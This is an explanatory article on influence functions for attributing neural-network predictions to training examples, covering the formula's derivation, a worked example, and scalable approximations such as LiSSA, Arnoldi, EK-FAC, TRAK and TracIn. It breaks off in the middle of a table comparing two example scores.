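# Influence Functions for Explaining Neural Networks: How Accurate They Are from Small Datasets to ImageNet

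## What does an influence function measure?

An influence function is the derivative of a trained model's parameters, or of one of its outputs, with respect to the weight of a single training example. It estimates, without retraining, how the model would differ if that example had counted slightly more or less in training, or had been left out. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to find data points that distort an estimate. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used it to explain neural networks' predictions by identifying the training examples that influenced them. Influence functions are part of the wider field of training-data attribution, which scores each training example by its effect on a model's output.

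The scores seem to be more reliable for some models than for others. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with the results of retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the checking procedure may cause the failures. Understanding this dispute requires knowing what the formula computes and what it assumes.

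### Training and the counterfactual question

A neural network turns an input, say a photograph, into an output, say a probability for each possible label. What it does with the input depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that the symbol $\theta$ stands for. Training chooses these numbers. It needs a training set of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each an input with its correct label, and a loss $L(z, \theta)$, a number that is high when the model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on example $z$. Training then looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

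$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The parameters that achieve the minimum carry a hat, $\hat\theta$.

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ lists the slope of the loss on $z$ along each parameter, so it points in the direction that increases this loss fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes its curvature. The higher the curvature in a direction, the faster the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in that direction.

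To explain a model's behaviour on a query, which is a test example or output, we can ask what the model would have done if a particular training example had not been there. Leave-one-out retraining answers this directly by deleting the example, training again, and comparing the results. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that scoring a whole training set this way takes $n$ retrainings, one for each example. A million images would therefore require a million training runs. The influence function is an attempt to get the same numbers from the one run that already exists.

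### Explaining by examples and explaining by pixels

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, are a more familiar way to explain an image classifier than influence functions. The equivalent for language models is a heatmap over the input words. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) observed that these methods treat the model as fixed and explain how it gets from input to prediction, and they asked instead where the model came from.

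Suppose a digit classifier reads a handwritten 7 as a 1. A saliency map might highlight the long downstroke as the part of the image the classifier responds to. An influence ranking might rank highest a few training images of 7s that somebody had labelled as 1s. Those images are a possible source of the classifier's response, and one could try to fix the error by correcting their labels and retraining. The ranking does not show which feature of those images caused the error.

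An explanation by training examples can also be checked. If the score for an example implies that removing that example would halve the loss on the query, we can remove it, retrain the model and see whether the loss halves. It is much harder to say what would make a saliency map wrong.

### From robust statistics to deep learning

Frank Hampel introduced the influence function into robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad. It gives the approximate effect on an estimate of "inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation" (Institute of Mathematical Statistics, *Obituary*, 2018). *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, viewed as a function of the whole distribution of the data. For the ordinary average, the influence of a value is its distance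 from the average. That distance has no upper limit, so one extreme value can change the average by any amount, whereas the influence of any value on the median is bounded. Hampel wanted estimators with bounded influence, and worked out how to make an estimate as precise as possible while limiting the influence of any single observation.

In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, R. Dennis Cook (1977) measured how far a regression's coefficients move when one data point is deleted, and showed that this can be calculated from the fit to the full data, without refitting. One of Cook's examples used employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but deleting it would hardly have changed the coefficients. Deleting 1951 would have changed them most. A point can therefore fit badly and have little influence, so looking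 for outliers is not a reliable way to find influential points.

The general formula reached machine learning through a textbook, Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), which Koh and Liang cite. Statisticians had mostly worked with tiny datasets; Koh and Liang mention a 1980 paper with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang showed how to compute the same quantity for neural networks, using only gradients and products of the Hessian with a vector. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, date the surge of newer attribution methods from Koh and Liang's paper.

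### Deriving the formula

The trick is to replace deletion, which is all or nothing, with a dial. Give one training example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimise the result:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the weight of $z$ and removes it from the training set. The derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ is the rate at which the parameters start to change as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero. Multiplying it by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing $z$, assuming the parameters keep changing at that rate.

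At a minimum the gradient is zero. For the reweighted objective this means

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon)$$

Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in parameters, and expand both gradients around the original $\hat\theta$, keeping only terms of first order in $\Delta$:

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\right]\Delta$$

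The first term vanishes, because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. In the bracket, the piece with $\epsilon$ in it multiplies $\Delta$, which is itself about as small as $\epsilon$, so their product is of second order and can go too. What remains is $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

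Koh and Liang call this style of argument "not fully rigorous". Deng and colleagues derive the same expression from the implicit function theorem, which makes the argument rigorous when the loss is strictly convex.

A person with a query $q$ usually cares about its loss more than about the parameters. By the chain rule, the change in that loss is the gradient of the query's loss times the change in the parameters:

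$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ turns this into the predicted change in the query's loss when $z$ leaves the training set.

Sign conventions differ between papers, which often causes confusion. Under the definition above, a positive value means that extra weight on $z$ raises the query's loss, so $z$ harms that prediction, and a negative value means that $z$ helps it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a paper on language models, flips the sign, so that a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction. Basu and colleagues give the effect of removal as $\mathcal{I}/n$, without the minus sign.

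The same method can estimate the effect of changing a training example without deleting it. To estimate the effect of correcting a label, one shifts weight from the original example to the corrected one, and the result is the difference between their influences. Koh and Liang stress that the correction need not be small, because the weight can shift gradually even when no intermediate label exists.

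### What each part of the formula contributes

Without the Hessian, the formula would only compare two gradients. Training examples that push the parameters the same way as the query would count as helpful, and the rest as harmful. Koh and Liang tested this using logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the query's label counted as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some degree. But many of the images that were actually harmful shared the query's label. One was a 7 so unlike the query that training on it made the classifier less likely to call the query a 7.

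The inverse Hessian corrects this by accounting for the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $z$. An example has little influence if its gradient points in a direction along which the other data vary a lot, because the other data then keep the parameters from moving far. A gradient of the same size moves the parameters much further in a direction where the loss on the other examples changes little.

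Influence also depends on the training example's own gradient. In logistic regression, this gradient grows with the example's loss, so images that are hard to classify or mislabelled have more influence than images the model already classifies confidently. A nearest-neighbour search, which returns the training images most similar to the query, uses neither factor.

### The assumptions

The derivation set $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ to zero because it assumed $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. If training stops early, some gradient $g$ remains. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum this adds the same term, $-H^{-1}g$, to the parameter change whichever example one reweights, so comparisons between examples can still be valid.

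Strict convexity means that the average loss is shaped like a single bowl. If the loss also has second derivatives and its Hessian $H$ is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction), then $H$ has an inverse. Strict convexity also means that retraining without $z$ always leads to the same minimum, so the counterfactual question has one answer. Linear regression meets these conditions as long as the data determine all its coefficients, and so does logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Deep networks do not, because their loss surfaces have many minima. Their training also often stops before reaching any of these minima.

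Finally, the step from $0$ to $-1/n$ must be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. This assumption is the easiest to check by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which estimates the centre of the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The minimiser is the mean, $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient of the loss on $x$ is $\theta - x$, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$.

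To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we first compute its gradient at the minimum, which is $4 - 10 = -6$. Its influence on the parameter is therefore $-1 \times (-6) = 6$, the distance from the average, as in Hampel's version. Multiplying by $-1/4$ gives a predicted change of $-1.5$, so the predicted new mean is 2.5, while the true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

A query at 1 has a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(4-1)^2 = 4.5$ under the original model and a gradient of 3. The influence of the 10 on this loss is $3 \times 6 = 18$, which is positive, so the 10 is harmful to the query. The predicted change in the loss from removing the 10 is $-18/4 = -4.5$. The loss actually falls to $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-1)^2 = 0.5$, a change of $-4$.

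The error in the parameter comes entirely from the second-order term that the derivation dropped. Removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, so $H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L$ is $1 - 1/4$ here, while the formula uses 1. Dividing the predicted change by $(1 - 1/n)$ corrects this and gives $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$, which is exact because a quadratic loss has no higher-order terms.

The loss prediction also has a second error, because the chain rule treats the query's loss as a straight line when it is a parabola. With the corrected parameter change of $-2$, the straight line gives $3 \times (-2) = -6$. This is further from the true change of $-4$ than the uncorrected $-4.5$, in which the two errors partly cancelled. Adding the curvature term of the query's loss, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$, to $-6$ gives the correct $-4$.

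Four numbers make a harsh test because each is a quarter of the data. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the predicted change is the removed value's distance from the mean divided by $n$, while the true change is that distance divided by $n - 1$. The prediction is therefore too small by $1/n$ of the true change, which is 25% for four numbers and 1% for a hundred. In a set of 100 numbers with mean 4, removing a 10 changes the mean by $-0.0606$, and the formula gives $-0.0600$.

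Cook's result for linear regression extends this to more parameters. The exact change in the coefficients is the influence estimate divided by $1 - v_i$, where $v_i$ is the leverage of the data point, a measure of how unusual its inputs are relative to the rest. For a simple mean, every leverage is $1/n$. In general, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so their average is $p/n$. With $p$ fixed, the typical error shrinks as data accumulate, though a point with very unusual inputs can remain an exception. More data therefore makes the approximation better in a convex model of fixed size. If accuracy falls from a small dataset to a large one, this error can't explain the drop, and the cause must be the network, its training or the way researchers check the estimates.

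### The datasets

Most of the accuracy measurements on image and tabular data use five public datasets.

| Dataset | One example | Classes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Four measurements of a flower | 3 | 150 in all |
| MNIST | Greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour image of an animal or vehicle, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
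| CIFAR-100 | Colour image of an object or living thing, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| ImageNet (the 1,000-class benchmark) | Colour photograph | 1,000 | About 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation |

Koh and Liang trained their logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST images, but used only a tenth of the training set for their small neural network because they had to retrain it many times. Basu and colleagues reused this smaller set under the name "small MNIST". CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class instead of 5,000, so each image makes up ten times as large a share of its class's training data.

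The models grow along with the data. For Iris, Basu and colleagues used a feed-forward network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and about 25 million parameters. If influence estimates are less accurate on ImageNet than on Iris, the cause could therefore be the network's depth, its parameter count, or the cruder approximations needed to invert a large Hessian.

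## How can influence be computed for a network with millions of parameters?

The influence formula contains an inverse Hessian, and a large network's Hessian is too big to store. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $6 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which would fill 2,500 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it directly would take on the order of $p^3$ operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters, or about $10^{22}$ here. A gradient of the same network has 25 million entries and fits in 100 megabytes. Practical methods therefore work with vectors of that length, or with matrices small enough to store.

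### One solve per query

In the formula $-\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$, the inverse Hessian stands between the gradient of the query and the gradient of the training example. Multiplying it by the training gradient first would mean solving a new system of equations for every training example. Koh and Liang start from the query instead:

$$s_q = H^{-1} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta), \qquad \mathcal{I}(z, q) = -s_q^{\top} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

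The vector $s_q$ is an inverse-Hessian-vector product. It does not depend on $z$, so it can be computed once per query and reused for the whole training set. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

The training gradients do not depend on the query, so in principle one could compute them once and store them. But for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 1.28 million gradients of 100 megabytes each would require about 128 terabytes. Researchers therefore either recompute the gradients, ideally for many queries in the same pass, or compress them.

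### Hessian-vector products and conjugate gradients

It is possible to multiply a vector $v$ by the Hessian without ever forming the Hessian. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \left.\frac{d}{dh}\, \nabla R(\hat\theta + h v)\right|_{h=0}$$

The software that computes gradients for training can also compute this derivative in about the same time as a gradient. That time grows in proportion to $p$ for one training example and to $np$ for all $n$ examples.

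Koh and Liang use products with $H$ to compute $H^{-1}v$ by minimising the function $\tfrac{1}{2}t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t$, whose gradient, $Ht - v$, is zero when $t = H^{-1}v$. The conjugate gradient method finds this minimum by choosing each direction so that it does not undo progress along the earlier ones. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product. In exact arithmetic the method reaches the answer within $p$ steps, and far fewer usually give a good approximation.

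Conjugate gradients lose little accuracy, but each step requires a pass through the whole training set. On ImageNet, fifty steps would mean fifty passes over 1.28 million images for a single query. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compared eight attribution methods on six datasets. They could use conjugate gradients on the four tabular datasets, but not on a CIFAR-10 classifier or on BERT, a language model they trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, because the computation took too long.

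### Damping

The minimisation works only if the function has a minimum, which requires the loss to curve upward in every direction. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. In a deep network, some eigenvalues are usually negative and many are close to zero. Along a direction with negative curvature, $\tfrac{1}{2}t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t$ falls without limit.

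The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for a small positive number $\lambda$. This adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so if $\lambda$ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, all the eigenvalues become positive and the inverse exists.

Damping also changes the influence score. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the exact inverse divides the gradient by $h$, while the damped inverse divides it by $h + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, damping shrinks the result by about 1% in a direction of curvature 1, but by a factor of 11 in a direction of curvature 0.001. When $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, so the influence score is approximately proportional to the dot product of the two gradients.

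Damping may be more than a numerical trick. Wei and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to penalizing the size of the parameter change, which keeps the change within the region where a quadratic approximation of the loss is reasonable. But researchers have no agreed way to choose the damping term $\lambda$. Wei and colleagues used 0.01 because it matched the effects of further training better than the 0.001 used in an earlier study. Basu and colleagues used 0.001 for an Iris network whose Hessian had no inverse.

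### The stochastic recursion (LiSSA)

To avoid passing over all the data at every step, Koh and Liang used a method that later papers call LiSSA, for Linear-time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm. It rests on the geometric series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{h} = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

With $h = 0.5$ the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. The same series holds for matrices, and one can compute it with a recursion that starts from $r_0 = v$:

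$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde H_j + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}$$

Here $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example, or on a small batch. Its expected value is the full Hessian, so each step is noisy but correct on average. After $t$ steps, $\alpha r_t$ is the estimate of $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}v$.

A user has to set the depth $t$, the scaling $\alpha$ and the damping $\lambda$, whose values depend on each other. The series converges only if the scaled curvatures stay below 2, so a network with high curvature needs a small $\alpha$. But a small $\alpha$ also shrinks the low curvatures, which slows convergence in those directions. After 5,000 steps, the sum has reached 99% of its final value in a direction with scaled curvature 0.001, but only 39% where the scaled curvature is 0.0001. If any direction still has negative curvature after damping, the recursion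 diverges. At a scaled curvature of $-0.01$, each step multiplies the previous result by 1.01, and 5,000 steps multiply it by more than $10^{21}$.

For logistic regression on MNIST, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products on single examples, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set, and the estimates were still accurate. One repeat was enough to identify the most influential images. Scoring all $n$ training examples for one query takes time proportional to $np + rtp$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, $r$ is the number of repeats, and $t$ is the number of steps per repeat.

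The recursion is harder to use on larger networks. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used a depth of 5,000 and damping of 0.01 on image classifiers and BERT. Extra repeats did not improve their results, but more depth improved them a lot, which suggests that cutting the series short caused more error than sampling noise did. The recursion was so slow that they ran it for only 50 to 100 queries and extrapolated the running time for the rest. Basu and colleagues compared the recursion with the exact inverse on Iris, where both are feasible, and found that the recursion was only slightly less accurate, though the gap was larger in deeper networks.

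### Using only the last layer

A simple way to shrink the problem is to treat all layers but the last as fixed and take gradients only with respect to the last layer's parameters. In a ResNet-50 with ten output classes, that leaves about 20,000 parameters, whose Hessian fits in an ordinary computer's memory. With 1,000 classes, it leaves about two million, which still requires an iterative method.

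Restricting the computation to the last layer also removes the theoretical difficulty of a non-convex loss. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression on the features those layers produce, so the loss is convex. Park and colleagues restricted LiSSA to the last layer because the recursion either diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers.

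The cost is that the estimate leaves out whatever a training example did to the features. If a mislabelled image mainly changed an early layer, its last-layer score will not show this. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, measured the loss on a German–English translation model. They took random sets of 4,096 sentence pairs, shuffled the translations of 256 of them, and ranked the pairs by self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. Using all layers, their best method found the corrupted pairs with an average precision of 54%, against 29% when they used only the last three layers of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation. (Average precision is high when the corrupted pairs come near the top of the ranking.)

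However, including more layers made the search for mislabelled images slightly worse for a vision transformer that other researchers had trained and that was then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for this experiment. Fine-tuning may change the earlier layers less, so ignoring them may do less harm.

### Arnoldi iteration

To avoid solving a new system for each query, Schioppa and colleagues used Arnoldi iteration, an algorithm from 1951 that finds a matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues by multiplying vectors by the matrix.

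The algorithm starts from a random vector $v$ and computes $Hv$, $H^2v$ and so on, each time removing the part that earlier vectors already cover. Repeated multiplication by $H$ stretches a vector most along the directions of highest curvature, so after a few hundred steps these vectors contain good approximations to the leading eigenvectors. The method keeps the top $m$ of them, $e_1, \dots, e_m$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$. The influence is then approximately

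$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) \approx -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\left(e_k^{\top}\nabla L(q)\right)\left(e_k^{\top}\nabla L(z)\right)}{\lambda_k}$$

The eigenvectors are the same for every example, so computing them once is enough. After that, each query or training image needs only $m$ numbers: the components of its gradient along the eigenvectors. Computing these does not require storing the full gradient.

Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 iterations, using 512 examples for each Hessian-vector product, for a ResNet-50 and for vision transformers with 86 million to 300 million parameters. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest model took 15 hours on a four-core TPU, a chip made for neural networks. For the translation model, the iterations took 139 minutes on 16 cores. The team could then score 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour, so a corpus of 100 million pairs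 would take about two days.

They also timed the methods on a network with 800,000 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. LiSSA took 4,900 seconds with ten steps per solve. Scoring with Arnoldi took 0.2 seconds with ten eigenvectors, and the paper describes LiSSA as about 10,000 times slower. But finding the eigenvectors took another 353 seconds, and with that time included, Arnoldi was about 14 times faster. The comparison also used self-influence, which treats every image as its own query, so LiSSA needed a separate solve for each image. For a single query, Arnoldi would save much less time, or none.

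The method's drawback is that it discards every direction of low curvature. These directions can matter most in the exact formula, because the inverse divides by the curvature. Schioppa and colleagues argue that a noisy estimate of the Hessian also does the most damage in these directions, since the variance of the result grows as $1/\lambda_k^2$. On a network with 3,000 parameters, small enough for an exact Hessian, Arnoldi with enough eigenvectors found mislabelled images better than the exact inverse did. Dropping the low-curvature directions can therefore help with finding label errors, but this result is not evidence that the scores are closer to the influence function, because the exact inverse gives the influence function by definition.

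### The Gauss–Newton matrix and EK-FAC

Negative curvature has two possible sources in a network, the loss and the network itself. Write the loss on an example as $\ell(f(z,\theta))$, where $f$ is the model's output, here a single number, and $\ell$ is a convex function of it. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L = \ell''\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top} + \ell'\,\nabla^2 f$$

The first term never has negative curvature, because $\ell''$ is at least zero. The second term contains the curvature of the network, which can have either sign. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the average of the first term over the training set. Dropping the second term treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. This approximation is accurate for examples the model already fits well, where $\ell'$ is close to zero. The matrix $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any positive damping $\lambda$.

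Conjugate gradients and LiSSA both work with $G$ in place of $H$. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, LiSSA matched the effects of further training better with the Gauss–Newton matrix than with the true Hessian. LiSSA with the true Hessian also ran out of memory on BERT.

But $G$ is as large as $H$. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces the memory and compute needed to store and invert it. Researchers first developed EK-FAC to speed up training. It first ignores all interactions between layers, which splits $G$ into one block per layer. A fully connected layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, so its block has $(MP)^2$ entries. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, that is still $10^{12}$ entries.

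The next step uses the structure of the gradient. For one example, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. If $a$ and $s$ vary independently of each other, the block splits into two small matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. The two matrices have $M^2$ and $P^2$ entries, or two million in all for the layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs. The inverse of the block is the Kronecker product of their inverses, so the two matrices can be inverted separately.

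Since $a$ and $s$ are not independent, EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of the two small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each combined direction from actual gradients. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to these values.

Fitting EK-FAC's matrices takes some passes over data, but only once per model. Each query then needs a few matrix multiplications instead of thousands of recursion steps. The gradients of the training examples must still be computed, and EK-FAC does not reduce that work. It also ignores interactions between layers and any pattern in the gradients that the two small matrices cannot represent. Wei and colleagues found it at least as good as LiSSA on three of their six datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the sentiment data, and worse on the other three.

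DataInf, a related method that needs even less compute, inverts a matrix for each example and averages the inverses, instead of inverting the average matrix. Its scores were almost the same as plain gradient dot products, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95, so the curvature term in its formula made almost no difference.

### TRAK

Park and colleagues replace the network with a logistic regression, for which good attribution formulas have existed since the 1980s. Their method, TRAK, has five steps.

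**Linearise.** Take the model's output to be $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct class. Near the trained parameters $\theta^*$, approximate $f$ by a linear function:

$$f(z, \theta) \approx f(z, \theta^*) + \nabla f(z, \theta^*)^{\top}(\theta - \theta^*)$$

With this choice of $f$, the usual classification loss equals $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression, for any number of classes. The inputs of this regression are the gradients $\nabla f$ instead of the pixels.

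Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. TRAK projects it to a shorter vector $\phi$, of length $k$, by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. The dot products between these shorter vectors approximate those between the full gradients. Park and colleagues used $k = 20{,}000$ for CIFAR-10 and $15{,}000$ for ImageNet. The random matrix would be too large to store, so their software generates its entries as needed.

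**Solve.** Stack the projected gradients of the training examples into a matrix $\Phi$ with $n$ rows. The scores for a query are

$$\tau(q) = \phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

where $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with the value $1 - p_i$ for each training example, so examples that the model already classifies confidently get low scores. The matrix to invert has only $k$ rows and columns. It plays the part of the Gauss–Newton matrix, and TRAK with one model is an influence function with that matrix. The full formula for logistic regression also contains a correction for leverage, like Cook's. Park and colleagues left it out because it hardly changed the results.

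Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave differently, and no training example explains the difference. TRAK therefore trains $M$ models, each on a random subset of the data, and averages over them. It averages $Q$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages.

The last step, **thresholding**, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. The reasoning is that most training examples have no real effect on a given query, so their small scores are mostly noise. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 non-zero scores per query because a class has about 1,300 images. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two tasks with only two classes.

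TRAK requires training $M$ models and computing projected gradients for each. After that, a new query needs one gradient from each model, a projection and a multiplication by stored matrices. TRAK takes much more compute than EK-FAC, which uses a single model, but much less than datamodels, the linear predictors that researchers fit on many retrained models. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the datamodels took up to 300,000 training runs.

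Someone who has only the finished model cannot average over several trained models. Wei and colleagues tested TRAK with a single model and found that its scores did not match the effects of further training well. TRAK also depends on the linear approximation of the network near $\theta^*$, which may fail if a change to the data would move the parameters far from $\theta^*$.

### TracIn

TracIn, a method from 2020, uses no Hessian at all. If one step of training uses example $z$ with step size $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, and the query's loss changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z)$. Adding up such terms over the training run gives an estimate of how much $z$ reduced the loss on $q$. In practice, TracIn uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters $\theta_t$ saved during training:

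$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^{\top} \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

A positive score here means that $z$ helped, the opposite of the sign convention for $\mathcal{I}(z,q)$. The method needs the gradients of the query and every training example at each of the $T$ checkpoints. Park and colleagues used random projections to compress each gradient to between 500 and 1,000 numbers, because the full dot products required too much computation. Using more checkpoints brought little improvement.

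Like any score computed without a Hessian, this one ignores the other training examples. It also ignores how later training steps changed the effect of earlier ones, which methods that differentiate through the whole training run account for. Computing it requires checkpoints saved during training, but developers who publish a model usually release only the final parameters, as Schioppa and colleagues note.

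On an MNIST network with 800,000 parameters, TracIn, which ignores curvature, found mislabelled images better than LiSSA or Arnoldi. It used ten checkpoints and took 42 seconds. Curvature seems to matter little, at least for finding label errors.

### Forward-only attribution

Recent work has tried to move computation from query time to an earlier stage. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, consider a deployed model that answers billions of queries and a developer who wants to pay the sources of its training data. In that setting, even one gradient per query might take too much computation.

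Their method starts from the trained parameters and gives one training example slightly more weight in the loss. It runs $T$ steps of gradient descent and stores the resulting parameter change $\Delta^+$. It then does the same with slightly less weight and stores $\Delta^-$. To score the example for a query, one runs the model on the query with each set of changed parameters and compares the outputs $F$:

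$$s(z, q) = \frac{F(q, \hat\theta + \Delta^+) - F(q, \hat\theta + \Delta^-)}{2\epsilon/n}$$

Here $\epsilon/n$ is the change in weight. Each gradient step adds another term to the geometric series that LiSSA uses, so with enough steps and some damping, the score approaches the damped influence function. But LiSSA sums the series for each query, while Ma and Nyarko sum it for each training example, before any query arrives.

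Scoring a training example $z$ for a query takes two forward passes and no gradients, so scoring a thousand examples takes 2,000 passes per query. With the same stored parameter changes, a single gradient of the query and a thousand dot products would give nearly the same scores. The method also has to store up to two vectors per training example, each with as many entries as the network has parameters. For ResNet-50 and all of ImageNet, that would take about 256 terabytes. The method therefore looks most useful when there are few sources to score, such as a handful of publishers, and the system running the model can't compute gradients.

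Ma and Nyarko tested it only on an MNIST network with 110,000 parameters. Its scores correlated at 0.49 with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, and at 0.022 with the effects of removing single examples. Both figures matched or exceeded those of the other methods they compared.

### Which steps repeat, and how long they take

The methods divide the work differently between the model and the query.

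| Method | Once per model | For each query |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Nothing | A solve in which every step uses all the training data |
| LiSSA | Nothing | A solve of thousands of steps, each on one example or a small batch |
| Arnoldi | Leading eigenvectors; components of the training gradients | One gradient's components along the eigenvectors |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer and their eigenvectors | One gradient and a few matrix multiplications |
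| TRAK | Training of $M$ models; projected training gradients | One projected gradient from each model |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints; projected training gradients | One projected gradient at each checkpoint |
| Forward-only | A short simulated training run for each training example | Two forward passes for each training example |

Conjugate gradients, LiSSA and EK-FAC also need the full gradient of every training example, and must recompute them all for each new batch of queries unless there is room to store them.

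Basu and colleagues, who used LiSSA for their large networks, report how long the influence computation took but give no unit. The times are 162.6 on MNIST and 136.4 on CIFAR-10 for LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,000 parameters on MNIST, and 4,323 and 3,858 for ResNet-50. If the figures are seconds, ResNet-50 took a little over an hour on each dataset. ResNet-50 has several hundred times as many parameters as LeNet but took only 27 to 28 times as long. Parameter count does not predict the time well in general, since VGG14, a 14-layer network, took longer than ResNet-50 on both datasets. Basu and colleagues give no times for ImageNet, whose training set is more than twenty times as large.

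### A fast estimate can still be wrong

An estimate can fail because the method approximates the formula badly, or because the formula itself does not describe what retraining would do. A small example shows how the approximation alone can change a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Training example A has gradient $(3, 0)$ and training example B has gradient $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the minus sign, the scores are:

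| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
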